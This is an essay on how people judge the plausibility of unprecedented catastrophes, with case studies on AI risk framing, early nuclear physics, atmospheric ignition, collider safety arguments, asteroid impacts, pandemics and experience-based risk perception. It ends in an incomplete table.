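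Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss). They found that the papers made many bold claims with little support and often described AI as if it were a human rival. This criticism is stronger than Grba's point about engineers' reading habits because it concerns the papers' arguments, so readers can check it against the papers.

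The opposite complaint is that films have made serious warnings sound ridiculous. The cryptographer Matthew Green, for example, divided the AI safety community into people with concerns that someone might be able to address and "people who saw Terminator too many times". A listener who accepts that description has a reason to ignore the second group without hearing their views. Bareis and colleagues, who are critical of these warnings, also remark that takeover scenarios may sound like blockbuster plots.

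In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner replies to Green that people turn to fiction because history offers so few examples of the end of the world. He sees this as the availability heuristic, which affects experts as well as the public. He cites an investor who warned about AI by comparing it to both risky virus research and *Jurassic Park*. Drezner is surprised only that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

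Each complaint could be true of some listeners. Evidence that films come up in conversations about AI supports neither, since people may mention a film because they are afraid, because they are not, or because everyone else will recognize it. Young and Carpenter's experiment is closer to a test of these complaints, but it measured whether people opposed a weapon. Someone can oppose a weapon without thinking a catastrophe is likely, or the reverse.

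To learn whether the science-fiction label discredits warnings about AI, researchers would have to give all participants the same warning from the same expert, tell only some of them that it resembles a well-known film, and ask everyone how likely the predicted outcome is. Supporting the claim that it does would take a result from such an experiment, and Green's joke is not enough. Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fiction made little difference to readers, which gives some reason to doubt the claim, but they tested a story about a stabbing rather than a forecast.

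### Why a film is not evidence

Yudkowsky objected to the use of films in arguments about the future in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who know that *The Terminator* is fiction still cite it as though it were a precedent, and the discussion then turns to how the real future might differ from the film. This singles out one scenario from a vast number without any evidence for it. Even someone who argues that AI will be nothing like *The Terminator* has started from that scenario.

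A scenario's resemblance to a film would be evidence about whether the danger is real if screenwriters depicted real and imaginary dangers at different rates. Suppose that 1% of alarming scenarios are real dangers. If screenwriters consulted scientists and so made films about 40% of the real dangers and 20% of the imaginary ones, resemblance to a film would raise the chance that a scenario is real from 1% to about 2%. If the shares were reversed, it would lower the chance to about 0.5%. Without a count of how many dangers of each kind have been filmed, people have no grounds for changing their estimate in either direction.

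A fear that came from a film may still be correct. If a researcher worries about AI only because of *The Terminator*, the worry is not evidence either way, and a listener should return to the estimate they held before hearing about it. Going below that estimate would require evidence against the danger. The same applies to a whole community of researchers, except that some of them may also have arguments that don't depend on the film.

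*The Day After Tomorrow* mixes true and false claims, so a claim's resemblance to the film does not show whether it is true. Reusswig and colleagues checked the film against the climate science of 2004. The film was right that humans were changing the climate and that the polar ice would melt. Scientists disagreed about whether warming could shut down the Atlantic current, but could not rule it out. A new ice age was very unlikely, and the claim that storms could cool the air by 150 degrees Fahrenheit in moments was false.

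## Nuclear energy and the ignition of the atmosphere: one possibility wrongly dismissed, one rightly ruled out

In 1914 the English novelist H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, in which scientists learn to release the energy of atoms and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932 and took it for pure fiction. Two years later he applied for a patent on a way to release that energy. During the Second World War, the physicists building the bomb considered whether it might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. Neither the release of atomic energy by a bomb nor the ignition of the atmosphere had any precedent, and only the first turned out to be possible. Much of the physicists' reasoning from the time survives.

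### "Moonshine"

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave the British Association for the Advancement of Science a review of a quarter-century of research on splitting atoms. He warned that hopes of getting power from such experiments were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting.

Rutherford based his view on an energy balance. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium with up to 700,000 electron volts of energy. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it and released about 17 million electron volts, about 25 times the energy the proton had carried. But protons have an electric charge, so nearly all of them lose their energy to the electrons in the target and stop before they reach a nucleus. For the machine to break even, at least one proton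 in 25 had to hit a nucleus, and the real share was far smaller. As the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* recounts, Rutherford concluded that speeding up the protons would take more energy than the reactions gave back. A writer on the physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls this perfectly reasonable in context.

Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on his exact words, and accounts differ. In one version, he said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine, which was true. In another, he said that scientists could not control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". Nuclear power stations proved that false in the 1950s. The wording from *The Times*, as reproduced by Today in Science History, doesn't limit the claim to present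 methods. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable printed in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments had "proved" such hopes to be moonshine.

Physicists did not find the idea of atomic power absurd in itself. In 1921 a professor at King's College London told the same association that atomic energy, if controlled, would provide "an illimitable supply of power", the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921) reported. Rutherford feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. People who dismissed atomic power in 1933 therefore had better reasons than its strangeness. The leading expert had a sound calculation, and earlier hopes had not been fulfilled.

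But the neutron, whose discovery James Chadwick had announced in February 1932, already offered a way around the calculation. It has no charge, so it can travel through matter until it meets a nucleus. Szilard, by then a refugee in London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. He later recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep the reaction going without a beam. The number of neutrons would double at each step, so one neutron would become more than a thousand after ten steps and more than a million after twenty.

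Szilard knew of no such element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He assigned his 1934 patent to the British Admiralty, explaining in a letter that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*). MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study of his efforts, concludes that he may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to alert the military, and that the patent achieved neither. Szilard also failed to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England".

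In late 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. This still did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible. A physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington recalls in an interview on Web of Stories that nobody yet knew whether the splitting released more neutrons. Experiments in 1939 showed that it did, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

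In 1933 Szilard had no evidence that atomic power would work. He had found a condition under which Rutherford's calculation would no longer matter, but nobody knew whether any element met it. A fair estimate of its chances at the time would probably have been well below even odds, but far from zero.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was more worried. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

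Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943, which he has not seen. The physicists may therefore have relied on somewhat different reasoning before the test.

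The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The 1946 report first estimates the energy gained. Air is mostly nitrogen, which releases much more energy in such reactions than oxygen does. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot air. Nobody had measured how often these collisions lead to fusion, so the three physicists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could, including that any two nuclei that touched would react.

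Energy is lost mainly through electrons. The fast particles that fusion produces pass much of their energy to nearby electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it mostly escapes, and the energy it carries away can't help heat the next region.

The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell to about 1.6 when the air was hotter than 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, even though they deliberately exaggerated the gains.

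But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. To absorb most of the energy that fusion released inside it, the hot region would have had to be a sphere with a radius of about 57 meters. By the report's figures, heating that much air would have taken all the energy from about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy.

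The report nevertheless ends with doubts, which Wellerstein quotes. It leaves open the possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning". It adds that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

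Teller had sounded more confident in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. James Conant, a senior official who watched that test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

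Later evidence removed most of the doubt. Weapon designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose, with fuel chosen for it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a nuclear explosion could not spread through the air or the oceans under any circumstances. They found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, as the oceans contain, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

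### Two correct calculations

Nuclear energy and the ignition of the atmosphere would have sounded similarly absurd. Each involved an enormous effect from a small amount of metal, and each was dismissed by an eminent physicist. A listener who relied on the absurdity heuristic would have rightly rejected atmospheric ignition but also wrongly rejected nuclear energy.

The two judgments differed in whether the relevant mechanism had been calculated, but having a correct calculation was not enough. Rutherford's was correct for beams of charged particles, and the mistake was to treat it as ruling out every way of releasing nuclear energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller covered far more possibilities because they assumed the worst plausible value for each quantity they did not know. If the air could not burn under those assumptions, it could not burn under milder ones, at least by the mechanism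 they had studied.

To show that an event is impossible, someone has to rule out every route to it, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one working route is enough to show that it is possible. Szilard could therefore undermine Rutherford's conclusion without finding any error in his arithmetic.

Few outsiders could have checked either calculation. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *accuracy of arguments that are seen as ridiculous*, points out that nearly everyone able to assess the risk to the atmosphere was working on the bomb. For everyone else, how convincing an argument sounds is a poor guide. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) argues that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence of truth. An outsider could still have asked what the calculation covered, and in Rutherford's case the answer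 would have shown that the question was still open.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders later raised a similar fear. Critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too, and that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole that would consume the planet. Physicists reviewed both dangers and concluded they were negligible.

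The main argument that colliders are safe was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying them. The comparison is imperfect because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would usually fly off at great speed, while one created in a collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore used three arguments in a 2008 review. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped and survived those that cosmic rays make. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

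Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did not claim that the colliders were dangerous. They objected to taking the resulting probabilities at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall chance of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's estimate.

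| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | About 1 in a million |

The last row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Given these error rates, a listener should treat that figure the same as one in a billion.

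A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make serious errors too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The RHIC safety case also had a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction five years after the collider started running.

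One objection is that an error could just as easily mean the estimate is too high. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

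The weak point is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows how to estimate. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability must be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. That seems too strict, because most errors in a safety argument do not mean the danger is real. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion rather than one in 1,000, allowing for error would hardly change the report's estimate.

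The formula still shows how to strengthen a safety case. Once the calculated risk is tiny, reducing it further adds almost nothing, so it is more useful to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If the three black-hole arguments each had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. They share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher, but it should still be much lower than for any one argument alone.

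### Stories of ignored warnings

Writers often retell Szilard's story because he was right. Collecting such stories can't establish how often experts are correct when their warnings sound fantastic, so the stories alone don't justify listening to those experts. Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different catastrophe and ten of them are right. If writers later retell eight of the correct warnings and 20 of the 990 mistaken ones, 29% of the retold warnings will have been correct, compared with 1% of all the warnings.

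*Warnings* (2017), by former White House official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, has this problem. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they began by noticing how often investigators discover after a disaster that an expert had foreseen it. Someone who starts from disasters will find mostly warnings that came true, and Shelf Awareness' article on the book, also titled *Warnings* (2017), describes all seven of its historical case studies as accurate predictions.

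From these cases, Clarke and Eddy derived a "Cassandra coefficient" for judging new warnings. It has 24 factors, according to a review by Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. One is "initial occurrence syndrome", meaning the predicted event has never happened before. This may well explain why officials ignored some correct warnings, but it does little to identify correct warnings in advance, because many mistaken ones also concern unprecedented events. Nobody can work out a factor's cue validity without knowing how common that factor is among mistaken warnings.

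Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) describes an attempt to use the coefficient. The reviewer, a professional investor, writes that thousands of people as competent as the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's 2008 near-collapse are always warning about some company, and that their good and bad warnings look much alike. He found that the coefficient would have given fairly low priority to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which the book counts as a success. For other warnings, his result was "a firm 'maybe'". The book only briefly mentions some failed warnings, such as *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine from the 1970s.

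AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) included such failures from the start. A researcher looked for people who had acted on a new and serious threat at least ten years ahead, without broad scientific support or much feedback on whether their efforts were working. None of the 20 cases was as clear an example as Szilard's. However, the researcher found the cases through internet searches, colleagues and a bounty for good leads, and spent only about half an hour on each. The scores measured how early and unaided the action was, not how often such people turn out to be right.

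The LessWrong discussion began with someone asking which arguments most people had found ridiculous but could not answer well, and whether those arguments had turned out to be true. Commenters offered germ theory and plate tectonics as ideas that proved right, and cold fusion as one that did not. One noted that failures are harder to choose because they now have good counterarguments, and it is difficult to know how strong they looked at the time.

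The best match for a warning of catastrophe was the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1961 argument that nuclear weapons would lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these has happened. Another commenter worried that this example is biased, since nobody would be around to discuss it if humans had gone extinct. That is a fair concern, but people could have survived the other two outcomes, and those have not happened either.

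In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that was not real. After checking the scientific literature, they confirmed only four as false alarms, including the US response to swine flu in 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were still undecided.

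This is good evidence that people call too many warnings false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but that does not follow. They counted a case as false only if a government had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. This excludes warnings that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. It probably also excludes most warnings that sound fantastic, since governments rarely regulate a danger they do not believe in.

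Even with a complete record, people could still disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one real danger. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) describe two approaches to forecasting that differ on this question. In their own research on superforecasters, they aim to catch as many real events as possible with few false alarms. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his coauthors prioritize warning of dangers that could bring down a whole system, even if many of those warnings prove false.

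## Asteroid impacts and pandemics: perceived plausibility beside estimated rates

No asteroid large enough to threaten civilization has struck Earth in recorded history, but craters on Earth and the Moon show roughly how often such impacts happen. Epidemics are much more common, and historians have death counts for many of them. Scientists can therefore estimate a rate for each hazard, and others can compare that rate with how seriously people took the hazard.

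### The giggle factor

In 1932, astronomers found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's, and by 1941 a Harvard astronomer had warned in print that such an object could hit us. Hardly anyone pursued the idea for the next forty years. Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) describes what changed, much of which he saw as a participant.

In 1980 Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported an unusual layer of the metal iridium in rock about 65 million years old. They proposed that an asteroid six miles wide had hit the Earth and killed the dinosaurs. Most scientists other than paleontologists came to agree, and in 1991 geologists recognized a huge crater in Mexico as the likely impact site.

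This persuaded scientists about impacts in the distant past, but they were slower to discuss the present danger. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison of NASA proposed a talk on that danger for a conference about the Alvarez hypothesis. The organizers rejected it at first, partly because they feared it would distort the debate about extinctions, but later allowed a poster.

Congress became interested before anyone had watched an impact. In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, an exaggerated NASA press release made headlines, and Morrison briefed congressional staff. The next year a House committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. The committee accepted that the chance of a large impact was "extremely small" but considered the consequences large enough to justify preparing. The resulting Spaceguard Survey report of 1992 proposed six telescopes to find 90% of the Earth-crossing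 asteroids wider than 1 km over 25 years. The telescopes would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

NASA did little with the proposal. Chapman partly blames the "giggle factor", his term for the ridicule the subject attracted. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids. A second NASA workshop, on deflection, made matters worse. It met at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and kept reporters out, while Edward Teller and other weapons scientists discussed schemes that drew on missile defense and even antimatter. Critics suspected that they were looking for work after the Cold War.

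The question about the weapons scientists was fair, but the estimate of the danger came from craters and telescope observations and did not depend on those scientists. Ridicule was one obstacle to the search for asteroids. Another was that the NASA official in charge thought the search competed with the basic research he preferred to fund.

### Which events changed which minds

In early 1993 a poll by the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only 25% of the public had heard of the impact hazard. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see with small telescopes at home. Chapman writes that this turned the hazard from a theoretical curiosity into "a very distinct possibility" in the public mind. This is an informed observer's impression rather than a measurement, but the collision did make headlines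 around the world for a week.

When comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in 1994, people learned that such collisions still happen and how much damage they do. Anyone who had doubted either could reasonably find the danger more plausible afterwards. The collision added almost nothing to what was known about how often such objects hit the Earth, because they hit Jupiter at least a thousand times more often and astronomers already had a solid estimate for the Earth by 1990.

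Public interest did not last long enough to get a survey funded. Congress asked for a new survey plan before the last comet fragment had hit Jupiter, but the plan took about a year, and by then the interest had faded. NASA advised against starting the survey, and in 1998 it was still spending only $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on searches.

Interest in asteroid impacts revived in March 1998, when astronomers mistakenly announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning a day later. Congress held hearings in May, just before the release of two films about impacts, and NASA promised to roughly double its spending on searches. Its goal was to find 90% of the asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years. According to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004), astronomers had found well over half of an estimated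 1,100 such asteroids by 2004.

In February 2013 an asteroid exploded in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave injured about 1,500 people and damaged more than 7,000 buildings, according to BBC Science Focus' *The sky is falling*. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic had judged in *The Impact Hazard* (1993) that impacts below 10 megatons posed virtually no risk, because the atmosphere stops most of them. The Chelyabinsk explosion released about half a megaton and killed nobody, so they were right about deaths, but it showed that a small asteroid can still hurt many people. Its effect on policy is harder to determine. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the budget for finding asteroids had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million, but part of that growth came before the explosion.

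People also doubted whether anyone could stop an asteroid, and the DART mission of 2022 addressed that doubt. NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body 151 meters wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). A European spacecraft that reached Dimorphos in November 2026 found a crater across the asteroid's whole width. These results give people a better reason to look for asteroids, though they don't change how likely an impact is.

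### A 3.1% chance that fell to zero

In December 2024 astronomers spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1%, but in February 2025 astronomers ruled out an impact (Scientific American, *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*). It was the first asteroid to prompt a threat notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*).

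The estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth often rises for weeks and then drops to zero. This pattern results from how astronomers calculate the chance, though it looks like a mistake. They can't determine a new asteroid's orbit exactly, so they work out a range of places where it could be on the date of the possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. New observations shrink the range. While the Earth is still inside it, the Earth takes up a growing share, so the chance rises even if the asteroid is going to miss. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

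If estimated impact probabilities are well calibrated, about one in 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% will hit Earth. The other 31 will look like false alarms to people who remember only the outcome. The 1998 warning was different because the astronomers who issued it had made an error.

### How often asteroids hit

*NEOMOD 2* (2023) reports that satellite records of explosions in the atmosphere suggest an asteroid about 10 meters wide hits Earth about every ten years, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. A newer model, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), gives about a quarter of that rate for objects of the same size. For larger asteroids, a table in Hayden Planetarium's *Coming Attractions* (1997) gives one impact per 1,000 years at 100 meters, one per 10,000 years at 200 meters and one per 100 million years at 10 km. These figures are old, but they show how steeply the rate falls with size.

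For asteroids wider than 1 km, *NEOMOD 3* estimates 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years, or one every 575,000 to 660,000 years. In 1998, Chapman put the rate at one every 100,000 years. The estimated rate fell by a factor of about six while the public and Congress came to take the danger more seriously. The estimated risk to people alive today fell further, because astronomers have now found most of the largest asteroids and can check their paths.

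Comparisons with familiar risks can mislead. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that an asteroid wider than 140 meters is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. That is correct as stated, but it compares an event anywhere on the planet with an injury to one individual, and most people would survive an impact of that size.

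Average deaths per year are a fairer comparison. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* puts the annual chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than 1.5 km at one in several hundred thousand and suggests it could kill a quarter of humanity. If the chance is one in 500,000 and the population is 8 billion, the average is 4,000 deaths a year, in the same range as floods and earthquakes. But floods and earthquakes kill people every year, whereas asteroids this large kill no one in almost all years.

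### Pandemics before 2020

Officials took the threat of pandemics seriously even though past pandemics left no visible marks like impact craters. The UK government's 2017 risk register gave an influenza pandemic the highest impact rating of any natural hazard or accident. In 2005 President George W. Bush, who had read a history of the 1918 influenza that summer, asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another pandemic.

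The World Economic Forum's survey of business, government and academic figures, published in January 2020, ranked infectious diseases lower, at tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The British officials were also thinking specifically of influenza. Their register treated any other new infectious disease as a separate and much smaller risk, which might kill up to 100 people in the UK. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 there. The officials had judged pandemics plausible by comparing them with past influenza, and they underestimated a disease that did not fit the comparison.

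Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a much wider set of precedents, 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 with known death tolls, they calculated intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended.

Severe epidemics are less rare than one might guess from the mild ones. Among intense epidemics, the chance of exceeding an intensity *i* is proportional to *i* to the power −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Marani and colleagues combined this relationship with the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the centuries, to estimate how often the worst epidemics occur.

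"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs once every 400 years on average, compared with once every 91 years at the time. It estimates that one as intense as COVID-19 occurs once every 59 years, based on the deaths reported in the pandemic's first 72 weeks.

The paper's best-known figure is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. This estimate assumes that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, which makes such a pandemic a once-in-209-years event. The factor of eight is the top of a range for some countries, so it is a high figure to apply to the whole world. The same formula gives 82% with reported deaths, which correspond to the 59-year interval.

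All of these numbers depend on the assumption that epidemics before 1945 are a good guide to how severe new ones will be. Marani and colleagues' ranges, such as 55 to 64 years for COVID-19, allow for errors in old death counts but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. The researchers also estimate that extreme epidemics will become about three times as likely if new diseases emerge three times as often, which recent trends suggest is possible.

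Even so, people may have little personal experience of a kind of disaster that has happened many times. If a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 comes every 59 years on average, about half of all 40-year-olds would have lived through none. For a pandemic like the one in 1918, the share is 90%. In 2019, most people knew of severe pandemics only from books, if at all.

### Learning from experience and from descriptions

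Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether it matters how people learn about a rare event. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

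One of the choices resembles buying insurance. A student could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking.

The pattern was the same for rare gains. When students could choose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 48% of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who learned about the options by clicking. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the probabilities chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who relied on experience chose as if rare events were less likely.

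The median student who clicked did so only 15 times, or about seven times per gamble, and a 10% event fails to appear in seven clicks almost half the time. Of these students, 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability predicts. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, while only 6 of the 13 others did. Recent clicks also had more influence, with the second half of a student's clicks predicting 75% of final choices and the first half predicting 59%.

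*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later analyzed more than 70,000 choices from this type of experiment. The gap was robust. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of it remained when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability implied. The gap was smaller than in the first study, at about 19 percentage points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 7 for choices between two risky ones.

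The experiments count an event as rare if its probability is 20% or less, while a severe pandemic has a yearly chance of perhaps 2%. Small samples therefore probably affect judgment more outside the laboratory. Students in the experiments could also click to see more outcomes, whereas people can't extend their own experience by centuries. By the rule of three, forty years without a severe pandemic show only that the yearly chance is below about 7.5%, with 95% confidence.

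Elke Weber, one of the experimenters, argued in 2006 that this is why global warming did not yet frighten people. Few had felt serious effects themselves, and statistics alone did not worry them. She also expected people to give a rare danger too little attention on average but too much just after it strikes.

### After a flood

Flood insurance in the United States is a good test of Weber's second point. The government sets the price, which does not go up after a flood, and homeowners can look up their risk on a public map. Most towns also have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information.

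In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance policies across the country over 18 years and 643 major flood disasters. After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the affected communities rose by up to 9%, then declined until the effect disappeared after nine years. The decline may be partly because people forget and partly because they move away, since the effect faded faster in growing communities.

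Television also had an effect. In places that stayed dry but received the same local stations as a flooded community, insurance rose about a third as much as it did in that community. Among these dry places, the increase was just as large where the flood history was quite different from the flooded community's. Homeowners who saw a flood on the news reacted to it whether or not it was evidence of their own risk.

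Most economists think that too few Americans have flood insurance, so some of the people who bought it after a flood were probably correcting an earlier mistake rather than overreacting. Letting the insurance lapse when the risk had not changed was more clearly a mistake.

### Normalcy bias

Commentators often attribute the neglect of disasters to "normalcy bias", a tendency to assume that life will go on as usual and to play down warnings that it won't. People living near Mount Vesuvius seem to show this bias. Hertwig and Wulff report in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* that nearly 800,000 people live in the volcano's danger zone despite volcanologists' warnings and cash offers to move. It last erupted in 1944, so most residents have never seen an eruption.

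The term names the behavior without explaining it, and it also covers people who have good reasons to stay put. A family near Vesuvius may take the warnings seriously and still decide that leaving its home and work would be too great a loss.

A general bias toward normality also can't explain why the same people dismiss one danger and respond quickly to another. South Koreans carry on as usual while North Korea tests missiles, but they reacted to COVID-19 sooner than most. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that experience explains both responses. By March 2020 South Koreans had lived through 147 missile tests without a war, and in 2015 an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had disrupted their daily lives. This explanation is plausible, but two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence for it.

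People sometimes react too strongly to a reported threat, so their bias does not always favor normality. In 1989 a Chinese news agency mistranslated a story and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China, which reportedly caused panic in some places.

### The two hazards side by side

The table uses COVID-19 and the comet's collision with Jupiter as the visible events. The sums of money cover different things for the two hazards, so they are better for comparing each hazard before and after its event than for comparing the hazards with each other.

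| | Asteroid impact | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
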